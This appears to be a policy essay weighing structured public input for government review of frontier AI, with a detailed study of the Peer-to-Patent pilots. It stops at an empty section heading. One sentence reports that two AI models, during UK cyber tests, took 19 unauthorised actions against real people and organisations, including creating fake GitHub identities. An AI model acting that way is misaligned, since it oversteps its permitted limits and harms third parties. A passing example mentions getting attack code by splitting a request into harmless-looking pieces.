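# Can structured public input improve government review of frontier AI systems?

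## How governments review frontier AI, and the argument for asking outsiders

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build these models, and government bodies in the United States and Britain now test some of them before release. The testers mainly check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They work mostly in private with the developer.

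Structured public input would let outsiders contribute to government reviews of frontier AI. A government body would collect information from them through a set form and within a time window, and would have to consider whatever passed a test of relevance. The US patent office has taken such input on individual patent applications, and US agencies have long taken public comments on draft rules. Whether a similar channel would improve the review of frontier AI depends partly on how well those older schemes have worked, and partly on what the reviewing agency (the government body that evaluates a model or decides a case) does now.

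### Testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), handles civilian testing. It began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 and have since updated their terms. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026.

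By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also tests models after release. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal can hide whether the model could have done what the tester asked. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, some of the work can happen in classified settings, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts, gives regular feedback. Every participant NIST lists works for the government or a developer.

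A second track opened on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others. The order also required officials to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early to protect critical infrastructure.

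Under the order, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Press reports tend to describe this window as running up to public release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. After the government's review, a model can go to chosen companies before anyone else sees it.

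The threshold covers only cyber capability. A model with ordinary hacking skills and an alarming grasp of virology would not meet it, although CAISI could still examine that model under its own agreements. The finished framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, and what outsiders know about it comes mostly from unnamed sources. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, that companies should submit a version close to launch, and that a mix of administration officials will run the review instead of a single agency.

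The order does set up one channel for technical information from outside government. In a clearinghouse formed by the Treasury with other departments, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. This covers software flaws that an AI model might find or exploit, but the order has no equivalent channel for evidence about the models themselves. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but that only sends information out of government.

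The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. This slightly overstates the director's role, because the order divides the standard-setting between the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. But the paper is right about the lack of outside scrutiny, since all three belong to the executive branch and the benchmark is classified.

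Officials have little formal power to act on an alarming result, because the order creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued a month earlier, in *Kicking the Tires*, that the president probably could not compel vetting. They considered the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, the most plausible legal basis but still a poor fit. They expected developers to cooperate anyway, because no company wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping a federal test, and because a working voluntary system helps prevent a mandatory one.

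The government has been tougher in practice. In June 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available again, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. TechTarget also questions how voluntary the review will be for vendors that work with federal agencies or bid for government contracts. The review itself carries no veto, but the government that runs it has shown it can stop a release by other means. That matters for the case for outside input, because evidence would hardly be worth collecting for a body with no influence over releases.

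Since the summer, the White House has become more directly involved in overseeing frontier AI. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force".

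*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November on ABC News, reported that CAISI had no permanent director and no longer published its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of $10 million a year. Any plan for it to read public submissions has to take that budget into account.

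### The states, Britain and the European Union

Three US states regulate frontier developers by statute. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It will make Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian model, which inspired the other two, as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their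 claims.

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, and its findings reach the public. It found that Anthropic's Mythos could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that Ball and Frazier estimate would take a human 20 hours. Nolan reports that during the institute's cyber tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub. In October the institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers and testers evaluate models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). The European Union relies on legal powers. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and require the provider,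 under threat of a fine, to restrict or withdraw it. The Act as passed set these powers to begin in August 2026.

### What counts as structured public input

The definition requires a set form so that contributors state a specific claim and attach the evidence, which keeps out general expressions of alarm. The time window ensures that information arrives while officials can still use it. The relevance test lets them set aside material that has no bearing on the decision. The duty to consider distinguishes the process from a suggestion box, because officials must read the relevant submissions, though they need not agree with them.

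Structured public input collects what people know, whereas an opinion poll measures what a representative sample of people want or fear. Contributors to structured input don't need to be representative, and one submission with a reproducible test can outweigh a thousand without one.

Paid audits gather knowledge from someone the agency or developer has selected, who works under contract and usually has privileged access. The Illinois audits will be of this kind. So would the main remedy that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, which is to have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors. Their staff have secure facilities and take no money from developers, which is a real advantage over an open channel for classified tests. But paid audits, like advisory committees, require somebody to know in advance whom to ask. Trump has commissioned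 a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Its members may be excellent, but a committee has a fixed membership and a broad brief, whereas an open channel is meant for people no official has heard of.

Case-level input from outsiders is information about one item under review, such as a patent application or an AI model. For example, an outsider might report that a particular model will write working attack code if the user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. Rule-level input is a comment on a general rule, standard or test method, such as an argument that a benchmark underrates every model because it gives each one a single attempt.

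Three precedents have a long enough record to learn from. Two are case-level, and both come from patent law. In Peer-to-Patent, volunteers looked for prior art (evidence that a claimed invention was already known or would have been obvious) and passed it to the examiner, the patent office official who searches for prior art and decides whether to allow a patent. Preissuance submissions, authorized by 35 U.S.C. 122(e), similarly let any third party send the US patent office prior art about someone else's pending application. The third, notice and comment, is rule-level. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and answers the significant ones.

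For AI, case-level input on an unreleased model has to arrive within a few weeks, from people who usually cannot access the model. Rule-level input can take months, and a draft test method can be public even when the models are not. Executive Order 14409 currently excludes both kinds of input because the benchmarks are as secret as the models.

### The argument in six premises

The case for a public channel is easier to test when its steps stand apart, each with the evidence that would count against it.

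1. Outsiders hold relevant knowledge that the agency lacks. A security researcher may have seen an earlier model from the same company slip past its safeguards, and a hospital's network engineer knows which old machines an attacker would try first. The premise fails if submissions mostly repeat what officials have already found, or if nobody can answer the questions that matter without the stripped-down versions that CAISI receives.

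2. Enough of them will submit it. Good evidence takes unpaid hours to prepare, and some of the best-informed people have signed confidentiality agreements. A channel that attracts almost no contributors would count against the premise, as would one that draws a crowd at its launch and hardly anyone two years later. "Enough" may still be a small number, since a single person with the right finding can be sufficient for a single case.

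3. The agency can pick it out at acceptable cost. The measure here is signal quality, the share of submissions that tell the agency something relevant that it did not already have. Suppose an official needs an hour per submission. If one in ten is useful, each useful item costs ten hours. If one in a thousand is useful, it costs a thousand hours, or about six months of one person's working time, against a review window of 30 days. Low signal quality sinks the premise unless sorting is very cheap.

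4. The information improves decisions. This is hard to observe, because officials can thank contributors, even cite them, and still decide exactly as they would have done anyway. The best evidence compares similar cases with and without outside input. If the error rate is the same in both groups, or if the only visible effect is delay, the premise is in trouble.

5. Interested parties do not distort the process. A rival developer has both the expertise to criticise a model and a commercial reason to hold up its launch, while the developer under review has every reason to send in reassurance. Self-interest alone proves nothing, since a competitor's evidence can be perfectly sound. Signs of capture, the steering of a public process towards the interests of those it is meant to check, would count against the premise. So would an agency's inability to tell real contributors from invented ones.

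6. AI review resembles the precedents closely enough. A patent examiner asks whether an invention was already known, and one dated document can settle that. An AI evaluator asks what people might do with a model next year. The premise fails if the older schemes worked because of something AI review lacks, such as a public description of the thing under review or an official who is legally bound to reach a decision.

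A channel for public input needs knowledge, contributors, a manageable way to sort submissions, an effect on decisions and some protection against capture. Moderate confidence in each of these conditions justifies less confidence that all five will hold. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. But the conditions also affect one another. Publicity that brings in more contributors also brings in more lobbyists and more poor submissions for officials to read, and a strict form that keeps out poor submissions may also put off busy experts.

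A public channel for AI review could work even if AI review had little in common with patent examination and rulemaking. But the patent office's experience would then be evidence neither for nor against such a channel, and only a trial on AI models could settle the matter.

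## How Peer-to-Patent worked and how many people took part

A US patent examiner has roughly 20 hours to read an application, search for prior art, write up any objections, deal with the applicant's replies and decide whether to grant a 20-year monopoly. Older patents are easy to search. Other prior art is harder to search, according to Lampe's *Crowdsourcing in patent examination* (2023), because programmers often document code badly, nobody keeps a complete collection of conference presentations, and examiners have limited access to published articles. Applicants must disclose the prior art they know about, but they don't have to look for any.

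Beth Noveck, a professor at New York Law School, thought this lack of information was the main reason weak patents got through. She wrote in *Peer to patent* (2006) that examiners could not consult the public or outside experts, and that many could not use the internet at work. She proposed that self-selected experts supply scientific facts about what was already known, and that the examiner apply the law and decide. In a radio interview with WNYC Studios, she said that the person who knows most about a new database technology may be a graduate student writing a thesis on it. Most applications become public after 18 months, so volunteers could read them, and the plan needed no new statute.

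Better information is worth paying for only if the patents matter, and the law professor Mark Lemley had already argued that most don't. In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), he estimated that owners litigate or license for royalties only about 5 per cent of patents. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse early by not paying the renewal fees.

He then estimated that doubling the examiner's time from 18 to 36 hours would raise the yearly cost of obtaining patents from $4.33 billion to $5.85 billion. He assumed, generously in his view, that the extra hours would cut by a tenth both the number of patents and the $2.62 billion that companies spent each year on litigation and licensing. The country would spend $1.52 billion to save $262 million. He concluded that it would do better to let weak patents through and leave the few important ones to the courts, where lawyers and experts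 spend hundreds of hours or more on whether a patent is valid.

Lemley also tried assumptions more favourable to longer examination. Courts had struck down 46 per cent of the patents whose validity they ruled on. If longer examination caught all of those, and weeded out licensed patents at the same rate, it would still save only $1.21 billion. But the 5 per cent figure was an estimate, which Lemley admitted troubled him, and several of his other figures were estimates too. Wasserman and Frakes (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, redid the calculation with newer data and concluded instead that more examination time would save more than it cost.

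Using volunteers weakens Lemley's objection because the patent office pays only for the staff time needed to run the scheme and read what comes in. The objection still partly applies, since volunteers can waste their time on a patent that nobody will ever enforce. It applies much less to frontier AI, where an agency reviews a few dozen models instead of 275,000 applications a year, and any one of those models may soon have millions of users.

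### From the applicant's consent to the examiner's desk

New York Law School and the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) launched Peer-to-Patent in June 2007. IBM, Microsoft, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Red Hat and Computer Associates had promised to enter their own patent applications. They also paid for the project, along with two foundations, the Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation.

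An application entered the scheme only if the applicant volunteered it. US law at the time required the applicant's written consent before outsiders could explain to an examiner why a document mattered. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2011.

The law school posted each volunteered application on a website for about three months. Anyone could register, join the group reviewing that application and discuss its claims. Members searched for prior art and uploaded what they found, with notes on how it related to the claims. Other members commented on each submission and rated its relevance, and members also graded one another, according to Nextgov's *USPTO encouraged by peer patent review* (2008). Afterwards, the school sent the ten best references to the examiner, who considered them alongside the results of an ordinary search.

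USPTO's *A New Pilot Program Concerning Public Submission of Peer Reviewed Prior Art* (2014), a reprint of a 2010 notice, sets out stricter rules for a second US pilot, which opened in October 2010. The school could now forward only six documents, and these had to arrive within 18 weeks of the application's publication. USPTO staff would remove any comment that did not concern prior art, such as an argument that the law should not allow patents on that kind of subject, and examiners had to consider everything that remained. Peer-to-Patent therefore met every part of the definition of structured public input.

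The limit on references was meant to keep examiners from receiving too many, but it was rarely needed. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Peer To Patent* (2012), a report on Britain's own pilot, found that organisers in the various countries had hardly ever had to shorten a list. Mitra-Kahn and Kim's *The Unintended Consequences of Crowd-sourced Patent Examination* (2017) found that only three applications in the first US pilot drew more than ten references. The average application attracted 5.3 registered users, some of whom posted nothing, along with 2.7 references and 3.3 discussion posts. The legal newspaper Daily Journal reported that the public voted on references only when there were more than ten. If that is right, the vote almost never took place.

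### Turnout from pilot to pilot

More than 2,700 people registered during the first US pilot, which ran until June 2009. More than 500 of them, or about one in five, took part in a review. The USPTO counted 603 pieces of prior art, an average of little more than one per active reviewer.

At first the project had too few applications and too few reviewers. The first year had room for 250 applications, all in computing. By the end of that year, 2,000 people had registered, but they had submitted only 173 pieces of prior art, on 40 applications, according to Patent Librarian's *Peer to Patent Review Program Update* (2008). The USPTO extended the pilot for a year, opened it to business methods and raised the limit for each applicant from 15 applications to 25. *Peer To Patent System May Become Model For Patent Offices* (Viana, 2008) reported that 88 applications had gone through the pilot by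 December 2008, and the project's second annual report put the total at 187.

Most people who registered did so in the first year, but about 430 of the 603 references came in the second. A fairly small group therefore kept the project going. Chris Wong, who managed it, told Viana that getting more people to take part was the biggest challenge. Michael Meurer, a Boston University law professor who supported the experiment, feared that interest would fade because the work was unglamorous.

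Sources disagree about how many applications the first pilot covered. The USPTO says it accepted 189. The UK Intellectual Property Office, using later figures from New York Law School, gives 223, of which 189 received responses. Mitra-Kahn and Kim collected data on 225 that had appeared on the website. The GovLab, the research group that grew out of the project, gives "more than 220" on its page *Peer to Patent*.

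These figures are mostly consistent. The law school seems to have posted about 225 applications, of which 189 drew at least one response, and the USPTO probably counted only those 189. The 603 references also fit a total of 225, since 603 divided by 225 gives the average of 2.7 that Mitra-Kahn and Kim found. The gap between 223 and 225 remains unexplained, but it is too small to matter because about 84 per cent of the posted applications got some response on either count.

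Japan began its own version, Community Patent Review, in the summer of 2008. It covered 39 applications. Takashi Ishihara, a researcher at the institute that ran it, told Viana that the organisers hoped for more active reviewers. South Korea also tried a modified version, which the UK office and The GovLab both mention without giving turnout figures.

Queensland University of Technology ran a small Australian pilot with the country's patent office from December 2009. Eight applicants volunteered 31 applications, for which 129 reviewers had found 106 references by June 2010, according to Patentology's *Peer-to-Patent Australia Trial Completes Community Review Phase* (2010). That is 3.4 references per application, slightly more than in the United States. IPwars' *Peer to patent Down Under* reported 27 references in the first eight weeks, so the pace did not drop after the launch, though a second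 batch of applications helped. The Patentology article doubted that so small a sample could support firm conclusions. Its writer's own practice handled one of the 31 applications, which drew a single reference.

The second US pilot was meant to test whether the idea could work on a larger scale. It raised the limit from 400 applications to 1,000 and added biotechnology, telecommunications and speech recognition, according to USPTO's *Peer Review Pilot FY2011*. The office reserved at least 150 places for small businesses, independent inventors and other small entities. The number of applications that took part is hard to establish. Lampe downloaded records of 520 applications from the project's website, apparently from both US pilots together. If so, the second pilot had about 295, less than a third of its limit.

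Britain's pilot overlapped with it, running from June to December 2011. The UK Intellectual Property Office invited comments on 172 computing applications and received observations on 11 of them, or 6.4 per cent. The website had 4,713 visitors from about 90 countries. The average visit lasted three and a quarter minutes, which is hardly long enough to read an application or search for prior art. More than 450 people registered during those months, but the British and American sites shared a sign-up system, so it is not known how many registered for the British pilot.

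The UK office compared its 6.4 per cent with the normal rate of public observations in the same field, which was below 0.002 per cent, or fewer than one application in 50,000. The increase is very large in relative terms, but almost any organised effort would have beaten so low a rate. The American and Australian pilots are a more demanding comparison, and Britain did badly against them.

### What brought applications and reviewers in

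American applicants volunteered mainly to get a faster answer. The USPTO moved their applications up the queue for free, whereas its regular fast track cost an extra $4,800, according to Mitra-Kahn and Kim. The Daily Journal reported that applicants heard back in seven or eight months, compared with 44 months for an ordinary examination. The 44 months seem to cover the whole examination and not just the wait for a first response, so the comparison probably overstates the time saved. Mitra-Kahn and Kim put the average wait for a first response at 25.3 months, so the offer was still attractive.

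The incentive affected which applications entered the pilot. Mitra-Kahn and Kim compared the pilot applications with a random sample of ordinary applications in the same technical fields. The pilot applications had taken 86 days longer to go from filing to publication, often because of missing forms or drawings, so their owners had more reason to hurry. Small entities accounted for 26 per cent of the pilot applications, against 20 per cent of the comparison group, and 8 per cent of the pilot applications also had a filing at the European Patent Office, against 22 per cent. The UK office notes that most of the first year's applications came from companies that were also paying for the project.

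The American turnout figures come from applications whose owners had agreed to public scrutiny and expected something in return. An AI developer who offered a model for public comment in exchange for a quicker review would be in much the same position. If an agency listed models without asking their developers, the British pilot would be the closer comparison.

Reviewers were not paid. Before the first pilot had results, *Bringing peer review to patents* (2007) endorsed the project's aims but questioned whether open-source software was the right model for it. Some people told the UK office that turnout was low because reviewers were unpaid. Commercial services do pay, and Article One Partners claimed to have given out more than $2 million in rewards. The UK office accepted that money might attract more people but was not convinced that they would send more useful documents.

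Students in the American project looked for reviewers. A student would write a plain summary of an application, use it to choose search terms and then contact specialists in that subject at universities and companies or through journals and blogs. In the American and Australian pilots, team members also sought comments on applications that had attracted few.

This recruiting probably brought in more prior art and discussion. Mitra-Kahn and Kim estimate that, across the first US pilot, each additional person in an application's review group was associated with about a quarter of an extra reference and one extra discussion post. At that rate, a student had to recruit about four people to get one more piece of prior art. The estimate could be too high if applications that were easy to attack attracted both more people and more references. But Mitra-Kahn and Kim think it unlikely that the students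 steered people towards the weakest applications, because the students were not experts in the technology.

Press coverage brought short bursts of attention. On 20 September 2011 the blog BoingBoing mentioned two of the British applications, and the pilot's website received about 500 visits in three days. Those two became the fourth and fifth most viewed applications in the pilot. Seven of the other eight in the top ten had been posted on launch day, when press coverage was at its height. The office added new applications every week until mid-September, but traffic still fell. People who knew of relevant prior art for an application posted in August may never have heard of that application.

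### Why Britain heard so little

The UK office deliberately chose the applications for its pilot itself instead of asking applicants to volunteer them. It wanted to know how public review would work as a routine part of examination, and volunteered cases could not have shown that. It did not need applicants' consent because British law already let anyone comment on a published application. The office included nearly all the applications in one branch of computing that were due for examination at the time, leaving out some for technical reasons such as an international origin.

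The resulting applications were varied, and included a slide-out mouse mat and a way of rescheduling instructions inside a processor. The UK office suspected that some of the more obscure inventions were outside the online community's knowledge. Owners who volunteer an application may also choose one that outsiders can understand, or tell colleagues and customers about it, while owners who had no choice about taking part had little reason to do either.

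Visitors to the British pilot's website could also see the results of the examiner's search for prior art, because in Britain the examiner searches before the application is published. In the other pilots, the examiner searched after the public had commented. One person questioned on Twitter whether a British application was new, then tweeted that the office did not think it was. Another told the office that the search results were discouraging reviewers. A third checked a large share of the applications and found that the examiner already had relevant prior art for the great majority of them.

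This could account for much of the shortfall. If the examiner had already found strong prior art for four applications in five, only about 34 would clearly have needed help, and 11 observations would be a respectable response. Some of the missing submissions would also have added nothing new. In that case the British figure understates how willing people were to help, and the American one includes some duplicated work.

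The lack of targeted recruiting is just as plausible an explanation. The office worried that seeking out critics of particular applications would seem to single out owners who had never agreed to take part, so it relied on general publicity. The launch led to more than 30 articles, an email went to over 7,000 newsletter subscribers, and computer science departments at Oxford, Imperial College and elsewhere responded warmly. But nobody contacted engineers who had built something similar years earlier to ask them about a particular application.

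Other differences may have mattered. The office posted all 172 applications within about 15 weeks, whereas the first US pilot spread its 225 over two years, so each British application had more competition for attention. The second US pilot was asking many of the same people to take part at the same time. Because of copyright law, British reviewers could send only a reference to a document, not the document itself.

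The UK office named the published search results and the lack of recruiting as the two clear reasons for its low turnout, with the wider range of subjects as a possible third. It could not say how much each contributed, because every British application was published with its search results, no applicant had volunteered, and nobody recruited experts for any of the applications. Comparing Britain with the United States or Australia does not separate the effects either, because all three conditions differed at once.

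If the examiner's search results discouraged people from taking part in the British pilot, applications for which the examiner had found little should have drawn more observations than the rest. But the pilot's 11 observations are too few for this comparison. To measure the effect of recruiting, the office would have had to seek out experts for some applications and not others, and it had decided at the outset not to do so for any.

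## Whether volunteers told examiners anything new, and whether decisions changed

A volunteer might submit a relevant document that the patent examiner's own search had already found. Even a relevant document that is new to the examiner might not change the outcome, since the examiner may have had other grounds for the same decision. Signal quality depends on relevance and novelty, but finding out whether public input improves decisions requires measuring its effect on outcomes, which is much harder.

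The pilots' organisers mostly reported how often examiners used a volunteer's document to reject at least one claim (one of the numbered statements that define what a patent covers). A press release of July 2009, reposted by extralaw (2009), credited the American pilot with improving patent quality. A few months earlier, IPBiz had criticised the project in *The bean-counting of peer-to-patent hits Hamilton* (2009) for tallying numbers instead of measuring its impact.

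The complaint was fair, because a first rejection is routine. US examiners approved only 11.4 per cent of applications at the first decision, according to research that Mitra-Kahn and Kim cite on applications filed between 1996 and 2005. Rejected applicants can argue back or rewrite their claims, and 63 per cent of the applications in Mitra-Kahn and Kim's own sample were eventually approved. A volunteer's document that supported a first rejection was therefore useful to the examiner but did not necessarily prevent a patent.

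| Pilot | Applications | Volunteers' prior art was useful | Examiner had not already found it | Effect on final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007–09 | 189 | 30 (16%), used to reject a claim | 15 (8%) | No reliable change in approvals |
| Australia, 2009–10 | 31 | 11 (35%), used to reject a claim | 8 (26%) | Not studied |
| Britain, 2011 | 172 | 6 (3%), rated useful | 2 (1%) clearly added something | Not studied |

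The American counts come from the USPTO, and the Australian and British ones from the UK Intellectual Property Office. Australia did best on both usefulness and novelty, but it had only 31 applications, so a few different results would have changed its percentages a lot.

Of Britain's six useful responses, examiners rated two simply as helpful. A third was equivalent to a document the examiner already had, and a fourth was a document the examiner had found earlier but not used. The other two were less relevant than what the examiner had found. Only one of the 11 responses contained something the examiner could not readily have obtained. The UK office was not surprised by the modest result, since a dramatic one would have raised serious questions about its ordinary searches.

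### A falling rate of use in the United States

Examiners used volunteers' prior art less often as the first American pilot went on. They relied on it directly to reject nine of the first 23 applications they considered, according to the project's first-year report. By May 2009 they had used it in 18 of 66, according to the USPTO's *Peer Reviewed Prior Art Pilot @ Glance* (2009). Later that year, a student project sponsored by the USPTO reviewed 125 first decisions and found that 26 used it (Loiselle, Lynch and Sherrerd, *Evaluation of the Peer to Patent Pilot Program*). The USPTO's final count was 30 of 189.

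If these counts are comparable, examiners used volunteers' prior art in 39 per cent of the first 23 applications, 21 per cent of the next 43, 14 per cent of the next 59 and 6 per cent of the last 64. Different people compiled the counts, and some of the last applications may still have been waiting for a decision. But the share fell steeply while volunteers were sending more than twice as many references as in the first year.

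The later references may have been worse, and the patent office may also have handled them worse. Loiselle and colleagues heard in interviews and at a meeting of staff and sponsors that the process had broken down towards the end and that examiners were not using the submissions. The office also temporarily lost some of them. A count of rejections can't show whether a reviewing agency received bad information or failed to use good information.

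### What examiners already had

Most examiners in the USPTO pilot searched for prior art and drafted their first decision before they saw any submissions from volunteers. The office therefore had a record of what these examiners already knew, which gave it an unusually good way to tell whether the volunteers' documents were new. The examiners then read the submissions and rewrote their drafts if any of the documents were better than their own material.

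Examiners saw the volunteers' documents only after finishing their own searches. This made the pilot easier to evaluate but less useful, because the documents could not save any search time and reviewing them was an extra task. Many examiners asked to see the documents before starting their own search.

In half of the 30 applications where volunteers' prior art supported a rejection, the examiner had found the same prior art independently. One likely reason is that volunteers and examiners searched in many of the same places. Loiselle and colleagues looked at a survey of the volunteers and found that the most popular search tools were Google and the USPTO's own website. Only four people mentioned a source outside the internet. Examiners relied mainly on the office's patent database and Google.

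Volunteers were supposed to help most by finding documents outside the patent databases, such as articles and manuals. These made up 225 (51%) of the 438 references that Loiselle and colleagues counted, and patents made up the other 213. Of the 26 applications with a rejection based on volunteers' prior art, 10 (38%) involved something other than a patent, so these documents were no more likely than patents to end up in a rejection.

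Some of the most useful volunteers probably did not search. One examiner remarked that the people who sent certain documents seemed to have known about them already, and that finding them would have taken the examiner much longer. An open channel is supposed to reach people with this kind of knowledge. An agency gains less from a volunteer who spends an hour with the same search engine its staff use.

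Pointing out a document that an examiner already has can also help. Lampe describes an engineer, uninvolved in the self-driving car dispute between Waymo and Uber, who asked the USPTO to re-examine one of the patents at issue. The engineer argued that the examiner had failed to consider prior art that the patent itself cited, and in 2018 the office rejected 53 of the 56 challenged claims. The request was not part of Peer-to-Patent, but its value would not have shown up in a count of documents new to the examiner.

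### Examiners' opinions

In *Pilot Concerning Public Submission of Peer Reviewed Prior Art* (May 2008), Harvey, the director of the USPTO's computer technology centre, reported the results of a confidential survey of 26 examiners. Fifty-nine per cent thought the volunteers' prior art was helpful, and 36 per cent had used it in a rejection. Twenty-four per cent said it included information their own search had not found, and 21 per cent said it included material the office could not access. Seventy-three per cent thought public review would be helpful as a regular practice. Several of these percentages are impossible with 26 answers, so some examiners must have skipped questions.

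Loiselle and colleagues reported on a later survey of about 100 examiners, which may have included some of the same people. Support for regular use was almost unchanged, at 67 in favour and 29 against, even though fewer examiners were getting anything they could use in a rejection. Only 22 of 90 said they had applied volunteers' prior art, and only 10 of 102 said that any of it was inaccessible to the office.

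Examiners may have valued help that the rejection counts don't measure. Some said the submissions helped them understand the invention, and their supervisors mentioned that volunteers' documents suggested new search terms. In 43 of the 125 applications, examiners also listed volunteers' prior art as pertinent but did not base a rejection on it. Nobody recorded how often the suggested search terms led examiners to better documents, and the surveys are weak evidence that decisions improved.

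The main complaint was about poor explanations. One examiner received two IBM manuals of more than 200 pages each, with nothing to show which passages mattered. Examiners have too little time for each application to spend hours looking for the point of a submission. Loiselle and colleagues suggested requiring volunteers to mark the relevant passages in any document longer than 35 pages, and lowering the limit on references from ten to four.

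### The yield per reference

According to the law school's final report, examiners used 41 references submitted through Peer-to-Patent to reject 38 applications. Dividing 41 by the 603 references the USPTO counted gives a yield of 6.8 per cent.

The two numbers come from different reports, which give different counts of the applications affected. The USPTO counted 30 and the law school counted 38, while the UK office quotes another figure from the law school, 36. If examiners used the same number of references per application in the USPTO's 30 cases, the total would be about 32 references and the yield about 5 per cent.

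Signal quality counts only references that were new to the examiner, which leaves 15 applications. At slightly more than one reference per application, that is about 16 of the 603 references, or less than 3%. This is a minimum because it excludes documents that informed the examiner but did not support a rejection.

Australia's yield was better. IPwars' *Peer-to-patent Australia* (2010) reported 106 references. Examiners used at least one new reference in each of the eight applications, so at least 7.5 per cent of the references were useful and new.

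Britain received only 11 responses, but 6 were useful and 2 clearly added something. The UK office suggested that publishing the examiner's search results might have reduced the number of contributions while making them more relevant. This is plausible, because outsiders who can see what an agency already knows can avoid repeating it, but 11 responses are too few to confirm it.

The American project was expensive for what its volunteers found. Its website and staff cost about $495,000 in the second year, according to Loiselle and colleagues. If the first year cost the same, the project spent roughly $66,000 for each of the 15 applications in which volunteers supplied useful prior art that the examiner had missed. A whole ordinary examination cost about $4,000. But most of the project's costs were fixed, and the website had room for 10,000 applications, so a larger scheme could have cost far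 less per application.

Loiselle and colleagues valued the benefit at only about $37,000 a year. They estimated how many hours volunteers had spent on the 26 successful applications and priced each hour at the cost of an examiner's time. But this measures the volunteers' effort, not the value of what they found. A document found in five minutes may save other companies millions of dollars if it stops a bad patent, or nothing if the patent would have been harmless.

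### Whether applications ended differently

Two groups of researchers followed Peer-to-Patent applications to a final decision. Mitra-Kahn and Kim, in their 2017 draft, compared the 225 applications from the first US pilot with their random sample of 580 ordinary ones. All but 17 had reached a final result by April 2017. The patent office had approved 66 per cent of the pilot applications and 62 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

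This simple comparison could be misleading because applicants chose whether to take part, and those who expected their inventions to survive public scrutiny may have been more willing to volunteer. The pilot applications were also more likely to go to senior examiners, who approve more applications than their assistants do. If the pilot applications would otherwise have been approved much more often than average, public input could have lowered their approval rate even though it ended up close to the average.

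Mitra-Kahn and Kim tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, something that pushes some applicants into the pilot but doesn't otherwise affect what happens to their applications. Ideally, the office would have admitted applicants by coin toss. Those admitted and those turned away would then have been alike on average, and any later difference between the groups would have come from the pilot.

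Mitra-Kahn and Kim used the number of days between an application's filing and its publication as a substitute for random assignment. Applicants who had already lost time had more reason to want the pilot's free fast track. In the sample, each extra 100 days of delay raised the chance that an application was in the pilot by about four percentage points.

Their results imply that each extra 100 days also lowered the chance of approval by about 1.4 percentage points. If delay affected approval only by bringing applications into the pilot, the four-point rise in participation caused that entire fall. Taking part would then have reduced an application's chance of approval by about 35 percentage points (1.4 divided by 4). The estimate was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard.

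Taking part also led to an estimated 1.5 more requests for continued examination, which applicants use to reopen negotiations after a "final" rejection. Examiners filed about 2.4 more search reports per application and added almost six more references after their first decision. Mitra-Kahn and Kim concluded that the pilot had created extra work for both sides without a clear benefit, and that the USPTO had been wise to stop it.

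### Problems with the instrument

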